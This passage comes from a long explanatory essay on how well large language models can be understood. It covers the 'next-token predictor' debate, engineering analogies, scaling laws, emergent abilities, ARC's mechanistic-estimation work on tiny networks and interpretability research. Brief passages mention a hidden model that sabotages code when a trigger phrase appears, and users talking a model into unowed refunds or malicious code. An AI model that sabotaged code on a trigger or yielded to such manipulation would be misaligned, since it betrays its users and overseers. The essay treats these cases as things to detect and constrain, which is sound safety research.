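For language, Zakai uses a passage about a soldier shouting at a large man called Crevyzik, a name he was sure hadn't appeared in any model's training data. A model summarised the scene correctly, and he expects the same with any other made-up name. The model may pick out names and treat them like variables in algebra, though he doesn't claim to know that it does. He adds that researchers who varied the wording of mathematics problems found models fairly robust to changes of name but much less so to changes in the numbers, which one wouldn't expect if the models treated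 everything as a variable.

### How much of this is about a word?

Guest and colleagues don't appear to have published an answer to Zakai. They could reply that he means something else by "understanding". Zakai more or less agrees, and says he doesn't think their definition is wrong. But someone who knows the laws of motion does understand billiards, even if they can't predict where the balls will end up.

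However, some researchers use the word in a technical sense. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By this definition understanding comes in degrees, and the builders have some of it. The Kimi Team used their knowledge of the arithmetic to stop their training run from going wrong. But knowing the structure, purpose and target function doesn't let anyone predict whether Large 4 will get a new kind of problem right, which is what people usually want to know about a capability.

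The comparison with a double pendulum also works less well here. The pendulum's motion is unpredictable because nobody can measure its starting position exactly. With Large 4, people have every number exactly and can find the model's answer to any question by running it, but they don't have a general description of what it will do on questions they haven't tried.

Part of the disagreement is about what networks do, rather than about definitions. Guest and colleagues write that networks "can only but provide correlations". Zakai admits that this could be true, since training might only ever find statistical shortcuts, but nobody has proved it, and it doesn't follow from anything the builders know.

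### From "only predicts the next token" to "cannot"

Outside academic papers, the argument is usually shorter: a language model only predicts the next token, so it can't plan, or reason, or write a correct proof. The first half is roughly true, but it is a description of how the text comes out. The probability of any text is

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a token given the ones before it. This equation holds however the text came about. Suppose a chess grandmaster types her moves into a computer. In principle there is a probability for each character she types, given everything before it, and a next-token predictor with exactly those probabilities would play as well as she does. So "it predicts the next token" doesn't rule out any behaviour that can take the form of text. Whether a real network can get close to those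 probabilities is a separate question, which depends on its size, its training and how much it can compute for each token.

The same is true when a model acts as well as writes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the next-token description accurate but misleading as a complete account. If software carries out the commands a model writes and feeds the results back to it, the model also chooses what to do next by predicting the next token.

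Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that a system can't have an ability because its operations also have a simpler, less impressive description. A brain can be described as cells firing, and that description doesn't mention chess, but people play chess. So the argument needs another premise, that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the ability. The example doesn't show that networks are like brains.

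Sometimes that premise is true. If a chess program only looks up stored positions, its limits follow from that description, because the description gives the whole procedure. The phrase "only predicts the next token" doesn't support the same inference, because it omits how the model makes the prediction.

Aaronson calls this habit "Justaism", a religion whose followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot, and conclude that nobody need worry about what AI might do. When a commenter on his blog wrote that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, Aaronson replied sarcastically that it would then only seem to change civilisation. He complains that Justaists confuse the question of whether AI will match humans at every task with the question of whether it will ever truly think. Someone could consistently answer yes to either question and no to the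 other.

One can argue from next-token prediction to a real limit, but it takes more work. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) tested networks on a simple planning task. The network saw a map on which several routes of equal length led away from a starting point, and had to write out the route to a given destination. During training, it saw the correct route so far and had to predict the next stop. After the first stop this is easy, because the network can look for the stop connected to the last one without considering the destination. Only the first stop requires planning, and the networks didn't learn to choose it, so in tests they picked a route roughly at random.

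The failure occurred both in transformers, the attention-based networks that most language models use, and in Mamba, which has a different design. The paper therefore attributes it to the training method rather than the transformer architecture. In some cases, networks learned the task when they had to predict the whole route without seeing the earlier stops. The paper also cites results showing that some multi-step problems become learnable once the training text spells out the steps. So the evidence supports the claim that networks trained in a certain way fail at a certain task, but not the broader claim that no next-token predictor can plan.

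### What the position does support

Guest and colleagues have a much stronger case against people who argue that networks may be conscious because nobody understands them. Not knowing how a tax program calculates a deduction is no reason to suspect that it has feelings. Zakai agrees that the inference is unsound, but adds that its conclusion might still be true for other reasons. He mentions one complication, which is that on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, whether a system is conscious depends on how it processes information, so it would matter which algorithms a network uses. Zakai doesn't find this view very convincing. Even someone who accepts it could only conclude that the question is open, since not knowing the algorithm is no more evidence for consciousness than against it.

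Knowing the architecture also supports some categorical claims about what a model can't do. Suppose a model's calculation takes in at most the last 128,000 tokens, and a randomly chosen six-digit password appeared only before that. The password is not an input to the calculation, so the model's output would be the same whatever the password was. It has a one in a million chance of getting it right, however good its training. (The software around the model could save the password in a file and show it again later, so the limit applies to the model alone and not necessarily to the product.)

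Memory is limited in a similar way. If each of Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 16 bits, the model holds 16.8 trillion bits. A random decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits, so no training method could get Large 4 to recite more than about five trillion random digits from memory.

These claims are as safe as the physicist's claim about the pendulum's centre of mass. But few people want a model to recite five trillion random digits. They mostly want to know whether it can do things like repair a faulty program, which they can't determine from the architecture alone. For example, Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench rose after the preview without any change to its architecture.

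## The engineers' case for reliable claims without complete understanding

Someone who wants to know whether Large 4 can repair faulty programs can test it on some. Engineers often work this way with things they can't fully analyse. The Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of air date from the nineteenth century, and nobody has found a general solution to them. Aircraft designers still make claims about lift and drag that passengers' lives depend on.

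Engineers would say that a claim deserves trust if the method behind it has a good record, even if nobody can follow the process the claim is about. This argument applies to neural networks only if they meet the conditions under which those methods work.

### A small wing in dense air

In the 1920s nobody could calculate accurately how a new aircraft would fly. D. W. Taylor, secretary of the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), wrote that people had to be able to predict performance from small-scale experiments, because flight tests were difficult and mistakes could be fatal.

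But a wing one-tenth the size doesn't automatically behave like the original. Air is slightly viscous, or sticky, and this matters more for small objects. The Reynolds number compares the air's momentum with its stickiness:

Re = ρVL / μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, L a length such as the distance from the front of the wing to the back, and μ the viscosity. If we write the equations of flow with every length as a fraction of L and every speed as a fraction of V, then well below the speed of sound these four quantities appear only in the combination Re, the Reynolds number. So we know, without solving the equations, that two wings of the same shape, at the same angle and the same Reynolds number, have the same pattern of flow, however complicated it is.

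A wing that measures 1.5 metres from front to back and flies at 50 metres per second in ordinary air has a Reynolds number of about 5 million. A one-tenth scale model at the same speed has a Reynolds number of only 500,000. Blowing the air ten times faster would restore the Reynolds number, but 500 metres per second is faster than sound, and air behaves differently at that speed. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes a better solution, making the air in the wind tunnel ten times as dense. Compressing air hardly changes its viscosity, so the Reynolds number goes back up to 5 million.

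The lift on a wing is ½ρV²SC, where S is the wing's area and C is a coefficient that depends on the pattern of flow. C is now the same for both wings. The model has a hundredth of the area in air ten times as dense, so at the same speed it produces a tenth of the lift. If the model produces 800 newtons of lift, the full-size wing will produce about 8,000.

NACA built a tunnel like this. *The Air Forces on a Model of the Sperry Messenger Airplane* (Munk and Diehl) reported tests of a one-tenth-scale model up to the Reynolds number of the real aircraft. *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel* (Jacobs) compared the same six shapes at 1 and 20 atmospheres (Reynolds numbers of about 170,000 and 3.7 million), which let engineers measure how much a test's scale affected the results.

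### Testing what the theory leaves out

Propellers were harder to design than wings, and for years designers relied on a catalogue of test results. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) reports that William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel between 1916 and 1926. They systematically varied the blade shape, airspeed and rotation speed, and recorded the results. Designers could then choose a propeller to suit an engine and an airframe without a complete theory of propellers.

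Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, checked the method on a real aircraft. They flew five propellers at 50 to 135 miles per hour and compared them with models of the same shape. The efficiencies were close, but the thrust and the power the propellers absorbed were both 6 to 10% higher in flight than in the model tests. Efficiency is thrust times airspeed divided by power, so errors of similar size in thrust and power largely cancel out. A designer could therefore trust the models more for efficiency than for thrust. The flight figures were also imperfect, since the engine lost about 3.5% of its power during the tests.

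Walter Vincenti, the historian who made these propeller tests famous, was an aeronautical engineer who had run one of the first large supersonic wind tunnels in the United States. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) describes his own experiment from the late 1940s. A new theory predicted that a triangular wing would have much less drag at one and a half times the speed of sound if its thickest part was near the front. He and his colleagues tested one wing with its thickest part 20% of the way back and another with its thickest part 50% of the way back. The first had more drag, the opposite of the prediction.

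The theory ignored friction. To check whether friction was responsible, the engineers coated the wings with glycerin, ran the tunnel for up to twenty minutes and dusted the wings with talcum powder. The powder stuck where the surface was still wet, which meant the air there had flowed smoothly. Smooth flow covered about three-quarters of the second wing but only a quarter of the first. Turbulent air causes more friction, so this difference explained the result. The theory had been right about the part of the drag it covered.

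The designers of supersonic wings understood their equations but would still have chosen the wrong wing without a test, so knowing how something works in principle is not always enough. Complete agnosticism is also hard to defend, because about a month of work with glycerin and talcum powder turned a surprising result into useful knowledge.

### Bridges, margins and warnings

The civil engineer Henry Petroski spent much of his career studying cases where this kind of confidence went wrong. *Success Through Failure* (Petroski, 2013) begins its history of suspension bridges in the mid-nineteenth century, when wind had destroyed many of them. British engineers concluded from these failures that no suspension bridge could carry railway trains and survive heavy winds. John Roebling studied the same failures to learn what had caused them. He used heavy decks, stiff trusses and steadying cables,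 and his mid-1850s railway bridge over the Niagara Gorge proved the categorical claim wrong.

His successors made the opposite mistake. They copied the general form of the Brooklyn Bridge because it had been such a success, but removed the features that had made it safe. First they dropped the steadying cables. Then the George Washington Bridge (1931) was built without a stiffening truss, and survived because it was extremely heavy. Finally designers gave up the weight as well. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1940 with a long, narrow, shallow deck, which rose and fell in the wind for four months before it twisted apart.

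A safety margin helps when a known danger is worse than expected, but it may do nothing about an unknown one. Engineers choose a factor of safety so that, for example, a cable they expect to carry 10 tonnes can hold 50. *Universal Principles of Design, Revised and Updated* notes that people also call it the "factor of ignorance", and it does cover a good deal of ignorance about poor steel or unusually heavy traffic. But the Tacoma Narrows deck, which had plenty of strength against the steady push of the wind, failed in a wind of only about 40 miles per hour by twisting, which its designers had not considered.

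Redundancy has a similar weakness. If each of two pumps fails independently on one flight in a thousand, both fail on one flight in a million. But if one failure in ten comes from dirty fuel that stops both pumps, both fail on about one flight in ten thousand, a hundred times as often.

Engineers therefore also limit how people use a new design and watch how it performs. A test pilot flies slowly and in good weather before trying harder conditions, and the manual for the finished aircraft gives maximum speeds and loads. This works only if people act on warning signs. The deck of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge was already undulating in 1939, but engineers disagreed about the cause, and Petroski writes that nobody seems to have feared a collapse. Engineers also learn from accidents, though this is the most harmful way to learn. If the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg, Petroski argues, other companies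 would have copied its design, probably with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats.

In a review of Petroski's work, the computer scientist Alex Groce says that only software engineers routinely expect to release failing products and fix them afterwards. This practice is reasonable when a failure means restarting a phone app, but much less so when the first failure could be a disaster.

Engineers usually attach conditions to their claims. A propeller has a stated efficiency at a given airspeed and rotation speed, and a bridge can carry a given load. By this standard, "Large 4 can repair faulty programs" is badly worded rather than unknowable, because it doesn't specify which programs, with what tools, or how often.

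### Alchemy and steam engines

Machine-learning researchers argued about this in 2017, in an exchange described in Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). Ali Rahimi, then at Google, had won an award with Benjamin Recht for a ten-year-old paper, and he said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, producing medicines and ways to make glass. But machine learning was starting to affect healthcare and elections, and he wanted such systems to rest on thorough, verifiable knowledge.

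Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He said criticising researchers for lacking a theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He also blamed this attitude for researchers abandoning neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could prove that training would succeed.

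The steam engine is LeCun's best example of an invention that came before its theory. Watt was selling improved engines in the 1770s, about fifty years before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics. But boilers kept exploding and killing people for most of the nineteenth century, so the steam engine also supports Rahimi's worry about using devices that aren't fully understood where lives depend on them. The telescope also came before its theory, though Kepler published an explanation of its lenses within about three years.

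His other examples are weaker. James Clerk Maxwell's theory predicted radio waves before anyone had deliberately produced them, although information theory came much later. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what a general-purpose computer could and could not compute, before anyone had built an electronic one. The Wright brothers had no full theory of flight, but they experimented carefully. *1903 Wright Propellers* describes how they ran wind-tunnel tests before designing their propellers, and concluded that a propeller is a wing that moves in a circle.

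In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that by rigour they meant better experiments more than extra mathematics. They complained that experimental work had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked, and they asked for controlled experiments like those in physics. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later suggested removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked. This method is similar to Durand and Lesley's.

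The histories of suspension bridges and cryptography both support Rahimi. Bridge designers kept what seemed to work without checking why. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares codes that predate modern cryptographic theory to alchemy. Some of them seemed secure for centuries until somebody found the right attack, so a long record of success is poor evidence of reliability when an opponent is searching for a case that fails.

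LeCun was right that people can build reliable things before they have a theory, but they have to meet Rahimi's requirements for reliability. LeCun also suggested that neural networks might never have simple theorems, just as the Navier–Stokes equations have no simple solutions. If he is right, wind-tunnel testing is a better model for the field than thermodynamics.

The habit Rahimi complained about persists. Each expert in Kimi K2 uses three tables of numbers in an arrangement that Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020. As bhuvanesh09 notes in *We are all word rotators*, Shazeer did not explain why the arrangement works and attributed its success to "divine benevolence".

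### Scaling laws

Training a trillion-parameter model several times to find the best version is too expensive. Developers instead train a range of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of a larger one. These curves, called scaling laws, are machine learning's closest equivalent to testing scale models in a wind tunnel.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made the method famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that when data and training time weren't holding a model back, its loss followed

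L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, quote the fitted values as α = 0.075 and N₀ = 8.8 × 10^13. A model with a billion parameters then has a loss of about 2.35, one with 10 billion 1.98, and one with 100 billion 1.66. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 16%. Since the loss is the average of −log p, these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 10%, 14% and 19% for the right token.

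Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computing power. They advised that, given ten times more computing power, developers should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more data. Companies followed this advice and trained very large models on relatively little text.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and came to a different conclusion. Their *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fits the formula

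L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, and E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data were, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other values are A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about the same amount of computing power and comes out at 1.94. DeepMind built the smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

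Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the earlier mistake on a setting that Kaplan's team kept fixed when it should have changed with the length of the training run. This resembles testing a model wing at the wrong Reynolds number. The measurements were fine, but they didn't apply to the case people cared about.

With better experiments, the method can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) claims that the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. That is OpenAI's own account, but the Kimi Team also relied on small experiments to choose how many experts to use.

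The equations of flow guarantee that the result of a test in dense air will carry over, because the tunnel recreates the conditions that matter. No established theory, however, guarantees that a scaling law will continue when a developer extends it beyond every model anyone has trained. Such an extension can be badly wrong. The drag coefficient of a smooth ball, for example, stays near 0.5 over a wide range of Reynolds numbers, then suddenly falls to less than half of that at around 300,000, as the air close to the surface becomes turbulent. The loss of language models has shown no comparable break so far, and Coveney and Succi accept that the law held over nearly six powers of ten.

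With an exponent of 0.075, halving the loss takes about ten thousand times as many parameters, so Coveney and Succi think that making models reliable enough for science by scaling them up is hopeless. The arithmetic is right, but the argument holds only if loss is a good measure of reliability, and they themselves call loss "slippery" and say that a lower loss isn't always better. They also leave out models trained to reason. Reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench without adding parameters.

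### Why single abilities are harder to predict

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such jumps by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If they are right, a developer might know a new model's loss to two decimal places and still not know what it will be able to do.

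Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from how people score the answers. Suppose a correct answer requires getting ten tokens right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. Although p rises by the same amount each time, a graph of the score looks almost flat at first and then climbs steeply.

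When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, the curves became much smoother. With larger sets of test questions, they found that the small models scored above zero. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two ways of scoring, one for multiple-choice questions and one that required an exact match, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

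But people often need an exact match. An accountant has no use for a total with nine correct digits out of ten, so for them the jump is real. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that someone might have predicted it. Doing so requires a quantity that changes smoothly and can be measured in small models, and a formula that connects it to the score people care about. OpenAI had both for a set of programming problems, and reported predicting GPT-4's results from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

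A 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and other colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, describes a further difficulty with multiple-choice questions. Suppose that as a model grows, the probability it gives the right answer rises from 30% to 40%, while the probability it gives the most tempting wrong answer rises from 25% to 45%. The model would then switch from the right answer to the wrong one. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probability of each wrong answer, which average loss doesn't measure.

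In 2025 the dispute was still unresolved. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of them. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the trend. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that many sudden jumps result from the scoring, but this hasn't given developers a general way to predict a chosen ability in advance. The original question was how ability changes with scale, and by 2026 that covered less of what developers do. The rise in Large 4's score, for example, came from further training at the same size.

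### Where the comparison fails

An engineer can look up the strength of a steel bolt and rely on it in any bridge, but no part of a neural network comes with a specification like that. No engineer chose what each attention head does, and its effect depends on all the layers around it. Rahimi and Recht noticed the same problem in training. Researchers adjust their designs to suit the usual training algorithm, so replacing it with one that fits the training data faster can make the finished model worse on new data. They called this a "leaky abstraction", meaning that researchers can't treat one part as separate from the rest.

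Redundancy is also less effective. A second copy of Large 4 used to check the first copy's work has the same parameters, so it is likely to share a misunderstanding that produced the original error. A model from another company is a better check, though it probably learned from much of the same text.

Limits on operating conditions are hard to apply to models because the users set the conditions. A pilot has good reasons to stay below an aircraft's maximum speed, but someone who wants a model to write malicious code is looking for the conditions under which it will. Staged release helps only while the developer keeps control. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 first, but once people have downloaded the parameters, the company can't recall them or see how people use them.

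The hardest problem is the number of tasks. A propeller has one job, and a handful of numbers describes its shape and the conditions it works in. Durand and Lesley could cover most of the useful combinations in ten years with 125 propellers. Nobody has a similar set of numbers to describe everything a person might ask of a language model. Wind-tunnel engineers also know that the Reynolds number has to match for a test to be equivalent to a flight, but nobody knows what has to match for success on one set of faulty programs to guarantee success on another. Tests still provide evidence about new tasks, but judging how much takes both statistics and a guess about which tasks are alike.

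Engineers can get some of their usual advantages back by limiting what a network can do. Suppose a shop uses Large 4 to answer complaints, and the model can offer refunds only through a separate program that rejects anything above $50 and allows one refund per order. An engineer can check that program line by line. If it works and the model has no other way to pay customers, the shop can say categorically that the model won't refund more than $50 on an order, no matter what its trillion parameters compute. The shop would still have to test whether customers can talk the model into refunds they aren't owed.

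## How fully networks of different sizes have been understood

An engineer can check a refund program line by line because it is short. If size is all that stops people from doing the same with Large 4, small networks should be easy to understand, and the difficulty should grow with the number of parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, has started with very small networks. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has failed to fully understand one with 432 despite a lot of work. Large 4 has about 2.4 billion times as many parameters as that 432-parameter network.

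### Ten parameters

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a few running values, called neurons, after each number. The smallest network has two neurons and takes a list of two numbers, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one.

ARC also wrote a version by hand that does this perfectly, and it is the easiest way to see the method. Call the two numbers x and y, and the two neurons u and v. After the first number,

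u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x)

so u − v always equals x. After the second number, the neurons have the new values

u′ = max(0, y − (u − v)) = max(0, y − x)

v′ = max(0, (u − v) − y) = max(0, x − y)

The first position then gets a score of u′ − v′, which is y − x, and the second position gets x − y. For the list 3, 5 the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly irregular weights. ARC showed that its possible inputs fall into six wedge-shaped regions. Within each region, the second position's score minus the first's is ax − by, where a and b are fixed positive numbers. The network is always right in four of the regions. The other two contain the near-ties, and in those a and b differ by about one part in 2,048. The network may therefore give the wrong answer when the inputs are as close as 1.0003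 and 1, but never when they are as far apart as 1.1 and 1.

ARC draws both numbers from the same bell curve centred on zero, so on a graph of x against y every direction from the centre is equally likely. The inputs the network gets wrong fill two thin slices that together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the network should fail on about one list in 13,000. ARC measured nearly the same error rate when it ran the network.

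Someone who has done the calculation can say flatly which lists the network will get wrong, including lists nobody has tried. An opponent of the three-move chess program has the same kind of knowledge about that program.

### A test of understanding

People can easily convince themselves that they understand something, so ARC wanted a test they could fail. The test compares a *mechanistic estimate* of a network's accuracy, which someone deduces from the weights, with the ordinary estimate, which comes from running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers.

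Random sampling is hard to beat. If a network's true accuracy is p and someone tries it on n random lists, the average squared error of their estimate is

p(1 − p) / n

For the 432-parameter network, p is 95.3%. Running the network on a thousand lists estimates p to within about 0.7 percentage points and takes roughly three million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A mechanistic estimate passes only if its error is no larger for the same amount of computing. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered copies of the network.

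According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a mechanistic estimate also must not assume, as sampling does, that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs and answers 1 on all of the hundred that someone tries. A statistician would guess that it nearly always answers 1. A mechanistic estimate may count those hundred answers, but any conclusion about the other 999,900 must be based on the network's structure. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

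Rare events help explain this counterintuitive rule. ARC imagines a model that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18, and sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Sampling is similarly poor at detecting a model that sabotages code when a certain phrase appears.

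ARC also has a stricter standard, called surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation assumes. A parameter being positive adds one bit, like a coin landing heads, and two numbers agreeing to within one part in 2,048 adds eleven. The explanation of the ten-parameter network comes to about 40 bits, including 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training put into it, because then no coincidence is left to explain. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets the standard.

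### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, there are too many regions for going through them one by one to be a good explanation. ARC instead found approximate symmetries that let it treat several regions alike. The resulting estimates roughly match sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding, though it is less sure than with the smaller network. ARC learned enough to build an improved network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

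The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes lists of ten numbers. Each neuron is either zero or positive after each number, so there are up to 2^160, or about 10^48, possible patterns of zero and positive neurons. Many of them probably never occur, but there are still too many left to check one at a time. ARC therefore looked for neurons with a recognisable function.

It found a pair of neurons that tracks the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the pair's previous values, and neuron 4 becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. For the list 3, 5, 4, neurons 2 and 4 hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0. Their sum is always the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative), and neuron 4 shows how much the latest number raised it. Three more neurons use this pair to compute what the maximum would be without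 one of the recent numbers. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

This roughly accounts for five neurons. The other eleven have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. ARC generalised the idea and built a 99% accurate network by hand, but it needs 22 neurons, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the ones in its design. The design therefore didn't show how the trained network solves the problem.

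ARC challenged other researchers to produce a mechanistic estimate for this network that matches sampling. Two readers soon made progress. One found a simple formula that predicts the output of four of the neurons from the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fits very well, but the reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this behaviour and hadn't looked at most of the other neurons. Martin Keane found that the network's internal state moves along a spiral as it reads the list, with an angle that encodes a number's position. A smaller correction distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after.

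ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, but asked him to deduce these patterns from the weights instead of observing them while the network ran. He posted more analysis and some code, and said he wasn't sure he had done exactly what ARC asked. Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. ARC said in January that it would consider success on most of the larger networks in the collection, including this one, a major research breakthrough.

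### Larger networks that are easier

The networks discussed so far get harder to understand as they get larger. But ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published later in 2026, describes much larger networks for which mechanistic estimates beat sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of layers without attention. ARC's examples have four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the network ARC couldn't explain. Unlike that network, they are untrained, and all their weights are random.

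ARC's method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of each layer's values from the previous layer's, through to the output, without running the network. In some cases it is as accurate as sampling but uses less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It gets worse with extra layers, but its advantage grows as the layers get wider, much as more molecules made the pressure of the litre of air easier to predict.

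Training destroys this simplicity. ARC's method starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them. In a trained network, more complicated departures can matter much more, and the method provides no way to identify which ones to follow. ARC hopes to solve this by recording structure as training creates it, but a researcher at ARC conceded that the group didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understood, and wrote that continued failure would be a huge red flag. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, but a winner wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because the contest uses the setup from the random-network paper.

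A network is hard to understand when training has put a lot of structure into it that people haven't identified, not simply because it is large.

### A clock with 113 hours

Some trained networks have a structure that people can recognise. The best-known example is a small transformer that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network's clock has 113 hours. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that the network learned. The network has roughly 200,000 parameters, several hundred times more than the one that ARC is stuck on.

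The network turns addition into rotation. To add a and b, it represents them as the angles wa and wb on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with a school formula:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

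With k = 1, however, the answer next to the right one scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values of k. With k = 40, for example, that wrong answer scores −0.61. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the computation and seeing whether the network's performance changed as they expected.

Nanda and colleagues also studied grokking, the sudden switch from solving only memorised sums to solving new ones. They measured the strength of the rotation procedure during training and found that it grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarising this work, explains that the parts responsible for the new ability were present before the test results suddenly improved, but noise from the memorised answers drowned them out. During that period, someone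 looking only at the test scores would have wrongly concluded that the network had only memorised sums.

Understanding one network doesn't explain all the others that do the same task. Zhong and colleagues later called Nanda's procedure the "clock" and found a second one, the "pizza", which uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint is near the centre when the points are almost opposite each other, so this procedure gives a weaker signal for some pairs of numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that a network can contain several such algorithms in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings is enough to produce different circuits (sets of connected parts that carry out the steps), but these are all versions of a single,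 more abstract algorithm. That may be right, but someone who wants to know which sums are hardest for a particular network still needs to know which version it uses.

The modular-addition network was easier to understand than ARC's because mathematicians had already studied the kind of computation it was doing. Once Nanda and colleagues noticed waves in the weights, they could use two centuries of work on Fourier analysis, which breaks patterns into waves. ARC's network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with sixteen neurons, and there is no ready-made theory of how to do that.

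### Inside Claude

Researchers can't work through a commercial language model weight by weight, so they look for larger units. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller commercial models at the time. Because individual neurons in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a stand-in for parts of the model, built from millions of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features represent something a person can name, such as a word or a topic. For a given prompt, the researchers traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer. They then changed features in the original model to test whether they had traced these influences correctly.

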